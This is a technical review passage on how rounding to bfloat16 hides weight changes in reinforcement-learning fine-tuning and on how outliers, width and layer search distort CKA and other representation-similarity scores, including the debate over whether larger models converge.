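Many training systems keep a more precise copy of the weights in float32 so that small steps can add up, but the network runs on the rounded copy. *Draw Once* (2026) points out that if training starts from a bfloat16 checkpoint, every weight begins in the middle of its rounding interval, as far as possible from the point where its rounded value would change.

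A separate problem is that a fixed tolerance ignores the weight's size. A weight of 0.001 can move to the next bfloat16 value, a change of about 0.8%, and still count as unchanged at a tolerance of 0.00001. Zhu and colleagues instead allowed a difference of 0.1% of the larger value. Different bfloat16 values are always further apart than that, so a weight counts as unchanged only if its stored value is identical. In a newer set of models, they found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Dividing by the weight's size makes the count fairer, but it can't recover changes that rounding has already removed.

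### Measuring at higher precision

If rounding causes the sparsity, storing the weights at higher precision should remove it. Zhu and colleagues report that *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) stored the weights in float32 and found that most of the sparsity disappeared, although performance didn't improve. Zhu and colleagues also raised the learning rate, which pushed more updates past the rounding threshold, and most of the sparsity disappeared. This second test isolates rounding less well because a higher learning rate also changes what the model learns.

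Several 2026 studies examined how weights change in a single training step. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. About 99% of the weights had nonzero gradients at each step, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. Roughly 95% to 98% of the weights were too large for one typical Adam step to change their rounded value, so weight size and learning rate alone predict most of the unchanged values.

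*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) compared the float32 and bfloat16 copies of the weights in a 30-billion-parameter model under five training setups. At each update, more than 99.4% of the float32 weights changed, but fewer than 1% of the bfloat16 weights did.

*Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) ran the same training in bfloat16 and in float16, which tests the effect of rounding directly. Float16 has three more binary digits of precision, so the gaps between the values it can represent are eight times smaller for ordinary weights. After four steps, 9.21% of the float16 weights had changed, compared with 1.16% of the bfloat16 weights. The ratio is 7.9, close to the factor of eight expected from the difference in gap size.

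The float32 count includes changes far too small to matter, so it shouldn't replace the old count as the true size of the subnetwork. *What Broke & Why* (2026) used a much stricter criterion, counting a weight only if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of its matrix's original weights. After 200 steps of full fine-tuning in a 14-billion-parameter model, no weight had moved that far. The table compares these counts, which come from different models.

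| What counts as a change | Period | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|
| Any difference in float32 | One update | More than 99.4% |
| Any difference in bfloat16 | One step | About 1% |
| Any difference in bfloat16 | Whole run | 8% to 64% |
| Difference above 0.00001 | Whole run | 4% to 32% |
| Difference above 1% of the matrix's standard deviation | 200 steps | 0% |

The relative change in that 14-billion-parameter model was only 0.001% by Euclidean length. The earlier warning about wide matrices applies here too, but the change would still be small. In a random matrix 5,000 units wide, the relative size of a rank-one update is about 35 times larger by the spectral norm than by the Frobenius norm, which would raise the figure to about 0.04%.

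Rounding also affects the training itself, since the network that runs doesn't contain the changes that rounding hides. In the comparison of float16 and bfloat16, training progressed more slowly in bfloat16, and stochastic rounding removed the difference. Stochastic rounding rounds each weight up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average, so small changes have some effect immediately.

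Without a float32 copy, the small steps are permanently lost. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) cites a developer's report of a robot-control model that scored 0% when trained without that copy and 94% with it.

### Small updates and the learning rate

Rounding can't fully explain the sparsity, because supervised fine-tuning often uses the same number format and changes most of the weights. The updates in reinforcement learning must also be small, and *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) measured an average change of length 0.03 for reinforcement learning, compared with 7.4 for supervised fine-tuning. In *Do We Need Adam?* (2026), a follow-up to the original study, Mukherjee's group also attributes the sparsity to near-zero updates combined with rounding.

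It is less clear that reinforcement learning itself makes the updates small. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, trained small models to imitate larger ones, using text written either by the small model or by the large one. Training on the small model's own text did not change fewer weights, which suggests that such training does not itself cause sparsity. At a learning rate of 0.00001, between 85% and 90% of the weights moved by less than a millionth, whichever model wrote the text. At 0.00005, between 52% and 60% did.

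This is strong evidence against the original conjecture, but it may not fully apply to training with rewards, because imitation gives a model much more detailed feedback than a reward does. Mukherjee and colleagues had supported the conjecture with a supervised run on the model's own selected answers, which left about 91% of the weights unchanged, compared with 7% for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. But the comparison used different models and didn't separate the effect of the text's source from the effects of other training choices.

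### Is there a preferred set of weights?

Separate training runs change the same weights more often than chance would predict. When Mukherjee and colleagues changed only the random seed between two runs, about 60% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms. In the layer they report, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, against a baseline of 37% to 47%.

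In bfloat16, small weights cross the rounding threshold more easily than large ones, and all the runs start with the same small weights. Both baselines ignore this and assume that every weight is equally likely to change. Suppose half the weights are small and change in 80% of runs, while the other half change in 20%. Half of all weights then change in each run, so the usual baseline for the seed comparison is 50%, but the expected overlap is 68% even if the runs have nothing else in common. A fair baseline would compare weights of similar size.

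Zhu and colleagues also rotated some matrices and reordered attention heads in ways that kept the model's function the same. The overlap fell to chance in the altered layers and stayed high elsewhere. They conclude that the geometry of the pretrained model steers the updates. The experiment shows that the starting weights matter, but it can't separate the effect of geometry from that of rounding, because rotation also changes which individual weights are small and reordering moves them to new positions.

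Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the updates, though sparse, had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, and inferred that they span almost the full space available to each matrix. Rounding could also produce nearly full rank, even if the update had low rank before rounding. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 4) and (3, 6) has rank one, but setting entries below 2.5 to zero gives rows (0, 4) and (3, 6), which has rank two. The stable rank would be more informative, because rank counts every direction equally, however weak.

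Retraining is a more direct test of whether particular weights matter. Mukherjee and colleagues retrained from the start, updating only the weights that had changed in the first run, and matched or slightly exceeded the original accuracy. But *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) found that training random subsets of 0.05% to 1% of the weights worked about as well as full training in models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Matching the original accuracy with one subset is therefore not enough to show that those particular weights matter.

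Better evidence of real structure comes from gradients, measured before rounding can hide anything. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, used the diagonal Fisher information, F, which measures how sensitive the probabilities of the model's own answers are to each weight. They prove that the expected gradient g of weight i satisfies

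|gᵢ| ≤ s√Fᵢ

where s depends on the training signal. In reinforcement learning, s² is the average variance of the reward among answers to the same prompt. A weight to which the answers are insensitive must therefore have a small expected gradient. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the 1% of weights with the highest Fisher values included 47% of the 1% with the largest gradients, compared with 1% by chance.

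Training only the top 0.1% of weights by Fisher value kept 85% of the improvement from full training, and training the top 5% kept 99%. Random subsets of the same size did much worse, which seems to conflict with the earlier result. One possible reason is that *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* tuned the learning rate separately for each subset size. Some weights have more influence than others, but with a suitable learning rate, a model may learn the same task through many different subsets.

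## Similarity between layers: when a few large activations set the score

The size of a weight change does not reliably predict its effect on the activations, so researchers often compare activations directly. They run the same inputs through two layers, two networks or two checkpoints of one network, and score how similar the resulting activations are. The usual score is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed for this purpose in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*.

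CKA divides out the overall size of the activations but keeps differences in size between inputs and between directions. A few inputs with very large activations can therefore make two layers look almost identical, or make two nearly identical layers look unrelated.

### What CKA compares

Suppose a researcher feeds n examples to a layer. The activations form a matrix X, with one row for each example and one column for each unit. A second layer gives a matrix Y for the same examples, possibly with a different number of columns. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

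CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where the double bars stand for the Frobenius norm.

CKA can also be calculated from the dot products between every pair of examples. The matrix XXᵀ is a table of these dot products for the first layer, and it shows which examples have similar activations there. YYᵀ is the same table for the second layer. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, with each written out as one long vector. It runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't require the layers to have matching units.

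Multiplying all the activations in X by 10 multiplies every entry in its table of dot products by 100, but that factor cancels in the division. Rotating the activations doesn't change the dot products, so it doesn't change CKA either. Stretching the activations more in one direction than in the others does change CKA.

Kornblith and colleagues wanted the score to respond to stretching. An older method, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), gives the same result after any invertible linear transformation, including stretching. They prove that a score with this property can't distinguish representations that have at least as many independent directions as there are examples, which makes it useless for very wide layers. They also argue that the size of a direction carries information, because networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar large directions. In their experiments,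 CKA matched corresponding layers of such networks where the earlier scores failed.

CKA also depends on the relative sizes of individual examples' activation vectors. If one vector is ten times as long as the others, its dot product with itself is 100 times as large as theirs. The Frobenius norm squares the entries, so this one counts 10,000 times as much as an ordinary example's. Dividing the whole table by one number doesn't change that ratio.

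### How much a large direction counts

The principal components of a set of activations are directions at right angles to each other, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Let λᵢ be the variance along component i in the first layer and μⱼ the variance along component j in the second. If rᵢⱼ is the correlation between these two components across the examples, then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ rᵢⱼ² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² √Σⱼ μⱼ²)

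Suppose two layers each have one component of variance 10 and nine of variance 1. The large components match perfectly and the small ones are unrelated. CKA is then (10 × 10)/(10² + 9 × 1²) = 100/109, or about 0.92, even though nine of the ten components are unrelated.

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, compare CKA with a less lopsided score called normalized Bures similarity:

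NBS(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖∗ / √(‖XXᵀ‖∗ ‖YYᵀ‖∗)

The starred bars denote the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Singular values are the factors by which the matrix stretches vectors along its main directions. The Frobenius norm squares these values before adding them. In the example, NBS is 10/(10 + 9), or about 0.53.

The next table compares two copies of these ten components, identical except that unrelated noise of the same variance replaces some components in one copy. The CCA column gives the mean squared correlation, which counts every component equally.

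| Components replaced | CCA | NBS | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| All nine small | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| The large one | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Cloos and colleagues derived the general rule that replacing one component lowers NBS in proportion to that component's variance and CKA in proportion to the square of that variance. They confirmed both predictions on five sets of recordings from monkeys' brains.

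Whether the squared weighting is a fault depends on where the useful information is. Cloos and colleagues tested this by using gradient steps to make random noise more similar to recordings of monkey brain activity. They then checked how well a simple classifier could read the monkey's task from the adjusted noise. For one brain region, noise adjusted to a CKA near 1 still held less information than the recordings did about whether the monkey had to attend to color or motion. The missing information was probably in components too small to affect CKA much.

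Artificial data optimized for a score can show what is possible when the score is high, but not how often trained networks have this problem. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt tested trained networks in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. According to a summary by Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, CKA barely changed when Ding and colleagues removed low-variance components, even where the removal made a classifier trained on the activations much less accurate. Ding and colleagues also point out that common scores give conflicting results on whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations. Differences in how the scores weight large and small components could produce this conflict.

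### Blocks of similar layers

The best-studied case of a few large activations setting the score first looked like a discovery about large networks. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained residual networks of many widths and depths on CIFAR-10 and mapped the CKA between every pair of layers in each network. The maps of the wider and deeper networks showed a large bright square, mostly in the later layers, where every layer had a very high CKA with every other.

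This block structure depended on a network's size relative to its training data. Narrow networks without a block developed one when trained on less data. The blocks appeared with every random seed, but layers in one network's block had very low CKA with layers in another's, even when the networks differed only in their seed.

Within a block, the first principal component explained most of the variance, so the formula above is approximately r₁₁², the squared correlation between the two layers' first components. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the first component from every layer and recomputed CKA, the block nearly vanished. This shows that the block came from one shared direction, but it doesn't show what that direction contained.

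In the 2022 paper *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, the same researchers measured how far each test image lies along the first component. Most images had small values, but a separate group had values orders of magnitude above the median. The same images stood out in every layer of the block, and they looked alike. In one 164-layer network, these images had blue backgrounds, while in a copy trained from a different seed, the images that stood out had white ones. This difference explains why blocks in different networks don't match.

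These dominant images also had much longer activation vectors than the others. To check that the background was responsible, the researchers filled a whole image with the color of a dominant image's top left pixel. In the network that responded to blue, a plain blue image produced even longer activations than the original, but a plain white one did not. The other network showed the opposite pattern.

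They then left the dominant images out of the comparison. Removing the top 10% eliminated the block in all three 164-layer networks they examined, and in one of them removing the top 1% was enough. This test is more informative than removing a component because it leaves the activations of the remaining images unchanged.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that ordinary CKA rises towards 1 when units greatly outnumber examples. This separate bias can't explain the blocks, because both block-structure papers used an estimator that avoids it.

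### Dividing each activation by its own length

If long activation vectors are the problem, one remedy is to divide each vector by its length before computing CKA. Each layer's table then contains the cosines between examples instead of their dot products.

Suppose that 1% of the images in a large dataset have activations of length 100 along one direction, the same in both layers. The other 99% have activations of length about 10, spread evenly over 100 directions and unrelated between the layers. Ordinary CKA is about 0.99, even though the activations match for only 1% of the images. Dividing each activation by its length lowers CKA to about 0.01.

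In real networks, Nguyen and colleagues found weaker blocks with cosines than with dot products, but the dominant images still affected the map. Their activations were long and pointed in similar directions, and the activations of the remaining images were also similar to one another. The cosine tables for all layers in the block therefore still showed the same two distinct groups, which gave those layers a high CKA with one another. Giving all activations equal length can't make a group negligible if it contains enough images. In one batch of 128 images, the wide network they examined had 14 dominant images and the deep one had two.

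Removing the dominant images also eliminated the blocks when similarity was computed from cosines or, in a third method, from distances between examples. The three methods then gave similar maps, as they already did for a small network without a block. A disagreement between dot-product and cosine CKA is therefore an easily computed sign that a few examples may be setting the score.

### Are the blocks real?

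The dominant images have very large activations, which a whole range of layers passes on almost unchanged. CKA correctly reflects this. But the bright square doesn't show that the layers are nearly identical for images in general, because it can disappear when the dominant images are removed, even with 99% of the images still in the comparison.

Some evidence from the 2020 paper suggests that layers inside a block do little for ordinary images too. Nguyen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of each layer. In networks without a block, accuracy rose steadily from layer to layer, but inside a block it hardly improved. They also deleted residual units one at a time while keeping the skip connections around them. Deleting units from the middle of a network with a block had little effect on test accuracy, unlike in networks without a block. These accuracies cover the whole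 test set, so a few blue images can't account for them.

Network size is a possible confound here, because larger networks are more likely to have both blocks and redundant layers. Comparing networks of the same design trained from different seeds partly addresses this, since the effect of deleting units still appeared to depend on how large and clear the block was. But a layer can change the activations a great deal without making the classes easier to separate, so layers can be redundant for classification without having nearly the same activations.

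It seems most likely that the blocks often accompany real redundancy and that CKA exaggerates it. In 2022, Nguyen and colleagues trained networks with a penalty that applied whenever the first component explained more than 20% of a layer's variance. The blocks disappeared, and accuracy rose from 94.3% to 94.4% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and from 74.1% to 75.1% for a 218-layer network on CIFAR-100. Deleting units from these networks would show whether the redundancy disappeared too.

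Randomly altering the colors of the training images also reduced the blocks, as one would expect if background color caused them. So did using batches of 16 images instead of 128. Several of the methods that weakened the blocks also made networks from different seeds look more alike, so part of the apparent difference between seeds may have been a difference in which background color dominated.

### Moving one example

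The blocks are a case of CKA being too high. Davari and colleagues show that it can also be far too low. They take two identical copies of a set of activations and move some of the examples in one copy by the same distance in the same direction. They derive the value that CKA approaches as the distance grows. When a single example x̂ out of n moves away from the rest, this limit is

1/(n − 1) × ‖x̂‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) × √D

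where D is the effective number of directions in the original activations, computed as (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ². If 100 directions have equal variance, D is 100.

The moved example eventually produces a component that outweighs everything else in its copy. The other copy has no such component, so the two tables of dot products no longer match. For an example of typical length among 10,000, with D = 100, the limit of the similarity score is 10/9,999, or about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 examples are still in the same positions relative to one another.

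Getting close to this limit requires moving an example very far. With 10,000 examples spread evenly over 100 directions, an example has to move by about 40 times the typical length just to halve CKA. An accidental movement that large would be strange in most datasets, but the dominant images show that training can produce outliers on a similar scale.

Moving a whole class can lower CKA without affecting classification. If a flat boundary separates two classes, one class can slide any distance parallel to it, and the same classifier still separates them with the same margin. Davari and colleagues add that the next layer can easily ignore such a shift, because a direction at right angles to all its incoming weights has no effect on its output. If the next layer does use that direction, the shift changes its output and a lower score is appropriate, but CKA is the same whether the layer uses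 the direction or not.

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) repeats a version of this test, moving samples while keeping the classes separable. CKA falls steadily as the movement grows, while the work's own score drops at first and then stays at about 0.78.

 

That stability is useful only if the score still falls when the function changes. As evidence that it does, the paper reports that the new score also passes Kornblith and colleagues' original test of matching corresponding layers.

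Davari and colleagues then altered whole CKA maps, adjusting networks to make the scores between layers as high or low as they chose, with little change in what the networks did. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes the same result, with preset CKA values reached across several layers.

Like the proof that rescaling can make any minimum sharp, this shows what is possible rather than what ordinary training does. It still weakens any argument that goes directly from a CKA map to a claim about function. Several published conclusions that rest on linear CKA may well be right, but a map alone can't establish them. Davari and colleagues list, among others, the conclusions that vision transformers have more uniform layers than convolutional networks and that deeper layers are mainly responsible for forgetting.

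### Comparing checkpoints during training

There is a good argument for using CKA to follow a network through training. Le, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *POUR*, study unlearning, which means removing a class or concept from a trained network. They need to compare the altered network with one retrained from scratch, and they want to ignore differences that come only from the randomness of training. They point out that learning-rate schedules, batch normalization and the unlearning updates themselves can all make activations longer or shorter overall. CKA is unaffected, since for any positive number c

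CKA(X, cX) = c²‖XXᵀ‖² / (‖XXᵀ‖ × c²‖XXᵀ‖) = 1

They also prove that CKA stays close to 1 when some units grow only slightly more than others. For example, if activations have equal variance in ten directions, stretching one direction by 10% gives a CKA of 0.998 with the original activations. Doubling it gives 0.82, and stretching it tenfold gives 0.34.

The defense is therefore correct for changes that affect all activations about equally, but changes during training aren't always so even. Nguyen and colleagues followed one dominant image through the training of a 164-layer network. At epochs 120 and 240, the image's activations became much shorter and the network's CKA similarity to its final state was very low. CKA doesn't divide out changes in the size of a few activations, and such changes probably account for much of those dips.

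A similarity map computed within each checkpoint can make a representation look settled while it is still changing. In a 110-layer network, the block of similar layers was partly visible in these maps after one epoch and hardly changed after epoch 20 of 300. But comparing each checkpoint with the final network showed that the activations inside the block, and the images that dominated them, kept changing until much later.

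The same weakness affects the use of CKA to judge unlearning. Le and colleagues treat low CKA with the original network on the forgotten class as a sign of successful forgetting. For airplanes in CIFAR-10, their method reached 0.23, the lowest of the methods compared. But moving a few examples could also lower CKA without removing any information. The network's 0.37% accuracy on airplanes is better evidence that it no longer recognizes them, and training a new classifier on the activations would show whether the information is still there.

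### Reading CKA and cosine together

One way to guard against outliers is to use a second score that weights the examples differently. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) does this for GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama-2. The researchers fine-tuned each model for sentiment classification, question answering and translation, both on clean data and on data with flipped labels, typing errors or grammatical errors. They then compared the clean and noisy versions of each model layer by layer.

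For each test example, they computed the cosine between its centered activation vectors in the two versions, then averaged the results. They also computed linear CKA. If noisy training only rotated all the activations, the cosine would fall and CKA would stay at 1. The cosine is meaningful because both versions started from the same pretrained model, so their units still roughly correspond.

Both scores were generally high in the early layers and lower in the later ones, which held more information about the task. The exception was translation in Qwen2. Flipped labels usually changed the activations most, and they also reduced performance the most. With 40% of the labels flipped, Qwen2's sentiment accuracy fell from 94.4% to 57.7%, whereas the same rate of typing errors left it at 94.2%.

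The paper calls a low CKA "definitive evidence" that the relations between examples have fundamentally changed. Davari and colleagues' result contradicts this, because one example can be enough to lower the score. The paper's finding is credible because the average cosine agrees with CKA. A change in a few outliers could lower CKA but would barely change the average cosine, since one example out of 1,000 can shift that average by at most 0.002, apart from its small effect on the centering.

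### Outliers in language models

Averaging over examples doesn't help if large values dominate every example. Many language models have a few activations that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest, often at the first token (a word or part of a word). *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In the middle layers of models with such large values, one or two components explained 50% to 90% of the variance, while in models without them it took hundreds of components to explain that much.

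*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that once a token with massive activations appears in a model, its activation vector keeps nearly the same length and direction through the following middle layers. The same conditions produced blocks in image networks. A CKA map that includes these tokens could therefore show a large block of similar layers even if the other tokens' activations change from layer to layer.

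Cosine similarity can fail here as well. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), which compares words across models, averaged the activations of all the tokens in each text and took the cosine of the averages. The cosine was about 1.000 for practically any pair of words, including random ones, because one early token dominated every average. Leaving out the first token solved the problem.

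The result of such a calculation depends on whether vectors are scaled to length 1 before or after they are averaged. Suppose each text has one token vector of length 1,000, identical in every text, and nine others of length 10 in unrelated directions. The cosine between two texts' averages is about 0.999, because the large vector dominates both averages and cosine divides by length only after averaging. If each vector is first scaled to length 1, the cosine falls to about 0.1, because all ten then have equal weight.

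*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares a language model's activations on clean and altered text, removing the five dimensions with the highest variance before computing CKA. This should help where the same few dimensions are always large, but the choice of five is somewhat arbitrary, and the removed dimensions may carry information that the model uses. The paper also ranks dimensions on the clean text alone, so one that becomes very large only on the altered text stays in the comparison and can still lower the score. Reporting CKA with and without the removed dimensions would show how much the score depends on them.

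## Similarity between models of different size: dividing out chance agreement

Researchers also use similarity scores to ask whether models represent the world more similarly as they get larger. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that they do, and that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this view, images and text are like shadows of the same world, so good models of either should recover the same structure.

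Testing this means comparing small models with large ones, so unrelated models should get the same similarity score at every size. With ordinary CKA, their scores vary with model size.

### The evidence for convergence

Huh and colleagues mainly used a score called mutual nearest-neighbor overlap. For each input, they found the k inputs with the most similar activations in one model, did the same in the other model, and calculated the share of neighbors in common. With k = 10, three shared neighbors give a score of 0.3. To compare a vision model with a language model, they gave the vision model pictures from Wikipedia and the language model the captions.

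Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a varied set of visual tasks had representations more similar to one another than those that did badly. The representations of better language models also overlapped more with those of vision models. Longer, more detailed captions increased this overlap, as expected if short captions leave out much of what a picture shows.

The overlap between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong or weak. With 1,024 pictures and k = 10, two unrelated models share 10/1,023 of their neighbors by chance on average, or about 1%. A score of 0.16 is therefore about 16 times the chance level, although 84% of the neighbors still differ.

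### Why CKA rises with width

CKA divides out the overall size of the activations, but a layer's width also changes the relative sizes of the dot products between them.

Suppose two layers have d units each, with random, unrelated activations of variance 1. In each layer's table of dot products between examples, the diagonal entries, which compare each example with itself, are about d. The other entries can have either sign and are typically about √d in size. The diagonal entries are therefore about 10 times as large as the others with 100 units, and about 100 times as large with 10,000 units. Both tables have this large diagonal, so they look alike even though the layers' activations are unrelated.

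With n examples, the diagonal entries contribute about nd² to the sum of squares in each table, and the other entries contribute about n²d. Only the diagonals match, so

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (d + n)

The next table gives the results for 1,000 examples. In the third column, the layers share a real signal, and CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited examples.

| Units per layer | CKA, unrelated layers | CKA, true value 0.25 | Neighbor overlap, unrelated layers |
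|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.01 |

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that with a fixed number of examples, CKA between layers like those in the third column approaches 1 as width grows, however weak the shared signal. Neighbor overlap depends only on which examples are closest, so its chance level is k/(n − 1) at any width.

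Real activations vary more in some directions than in others. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of CKA when the examples are paired at random:

√(D₁D₂) / (n − 1)

Here D₁ and D₂ are the effective numbers of directions in the two sets of activations, as defined in the previous section. Width raises the chance level only if the activations spread over more directions. If one direction dominates a wide layer, its D is close to 1, so the chance level is very low.

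Because the diagonal entries cause the problem, one fix is to set them to zero. Debiased CKA does this and also corrects for the effect of centering. Its values range from −1 to 1 and average zero for unrelated data at any width.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* compares image networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. Shuffling the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures lowered ordinary CKA only slightly for fMRI scans and not at all for magnetic recordings. Debiased CKA was zero for all the shuffled data. With the correct pairing, it was slightly positive for the fMRI scans and still about zero for the magnetic recordings.

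### Searching for the best pair of layers

Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two models should match, so they often score every pair and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 40-layer models have 1,600. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean with 144 pairs and 3.4 with 1,600. Neighboring layers have similar scores, which makes this increase smaller but doesn't remove it.

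Gröger and colleagues confirmed this with random data arranged as models of 2 to 128 layers. The highest CKA rose with the number of layers, although no two layers were related. Deeper models also tend to be wider, so both effects usually favor larger models.

### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring chance agreement in the models themselves:

1. Give both models the same n inputs, score every pair of layers and record the highest score, s.
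2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each picture has a random caption. Using the same shuffle for all the layers, score every pair again and record the highest score.
3. Repeat the second step with 200 to 500 different shuffles.
4. Sort the real score together with the shuffled ones, and take the value at the 95% point as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values, counting from the lowest.
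5. Calculate the calibrated score, (s − τ)/(1 − τ), and replace it with zero if it is negative.

Shuffling breaks the match between the inputs but leaves each model's width, depth and outliers unchanged. Taking the maximum within each shuffle is essential. When Gröger and colleagues calibrated each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum, the scores of unrelated models still rose with depth.

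The method assumes the inputs are interchangeable. Frames from the same video are not, for example, so the shuffle would have to keep them together.

In tests on unrelated random data, calibrated scores stayed at zero across widths and sample sizes, with false positives in at most 5% of cases. Gröger and colleagues also compared vision transformers of different widths on the same 1,024 pictures. The threshold rose with the two models' combined width (correlation 0.88), so the width effect is not limited to random data.

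### What survived calibration

They then applied the method to 12 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families and 17 vision models, 204 pairs in all. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability. The figures for Procrustes similarity, which measures how closely one set of activations can be rotated onto another, cover only 48 pairs.

| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
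|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbor overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbor overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Calibration removed much of the trend in the global scores, which depend on the distances between all the inputs, but hardly changed the trend in neighbor overlap. All 204 pairs were still significantly more similar than chance by both kinds of score. A comparison of video and language models showed the same difference between the two kinds of score, though neighbor overlap rose clearly with language-model capability only for the larger video models.

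Gröger and colleagues also tested whether models share the distances between nearby inputs, using a version of CKA that replaces each dot product with exp(−r²/2σ²), where r is the distance between two inputs. A small σ makes the score depend only on very close inputs. At σ = 0.1, calibrated scores were about zero, and most pairs of models were no more similar than chance. They concluded that models are converging on which inputs are neighbors but not on how far apart those neighbors are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Aristotle's account of relations.

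The evidence about distances is weaker than the evidence about neighbors. If activations have length 1, as in Huh and colleagues' method, two inputs at a distance of 0.5 get an entry of exp(−12.5), or about 0.000004, while each input's entry with itself is 1. The comparison then depends almost entirely on the diagonal entries, which are the same for every model. This would explain why the uncalibrated scores were close to 1, and it means the test could miss real agreement about ordinary distances. At σ = 0.5, the same entry is 0.61, and the models were significantly similar. Their calibrated similarity at this setting rose with scale before levelling off.

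### Did the protocol create the contrast?

Shi and colleagues replied in October 2026 that global convergence is still an open question. They point out that CKA can fall even when two models rank the distances between inputs in the same order. Suppose three inputs lie at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from one another in one model, and at 1, 1.41 and 1.73 in another. Every input has the same nearest neighbor in both models, so neighbor overlap is perfect, but CKA is 0.96. With more inputs and a stronger distortion, CKA can come close to zero.

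A curved relationship between the two models' distances probably doesn't explain why neighbor overlap and CKA gave different results. Shi and colleagues predicted one model's squared distances from the other's in 136 pairs of vision and language models. Allowing any order-preserving curve instead of a straight line typically explained at most about 0.1% more of the variation.

They also object to how the maximum is calibrated. The pair of layers with the highest chance level tends to set the threshold, even if another pair has the highest real score. For example, one might compare each of two models of different sizes with the same vision model at two layers.

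| Language model | Layer | CKA | Chance level | CKA calibrated for that layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Middle | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Smaller | Late | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Larger | Middle | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Larger | Late | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

The middle and late layers are both more similar to the vision model in the larger model than in the smaller one, with or without calibration. But the calibrated maximum combines the highest score, which comes from the middle layer, with the threshold from the late layer. It is (0.50 − 0.35)/0.65 = 0.23 for the smaller model and (0.55 − 0.45)/0.55 = 0.18 for the larger one, so similarity appears to fall with size.

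Shi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between CKA and model size in four families of language models, using the highest CKA score over all pairs of layers.

| Family | Parameters | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

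The trend held only in Pythia, the one family whose raw score grew faster than the highest chance level. When the researchers instead compared models at a fixed depth, the middle or last layer, calibration didn't reverse the CKA trend in any family.

These results make it plausible, but not certain, that the protocol removed a real trend. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. For LLaMA-1, Shi and colleagues also calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum. They had predicted that the trend would keep its direction, but it reversed to −0.88.

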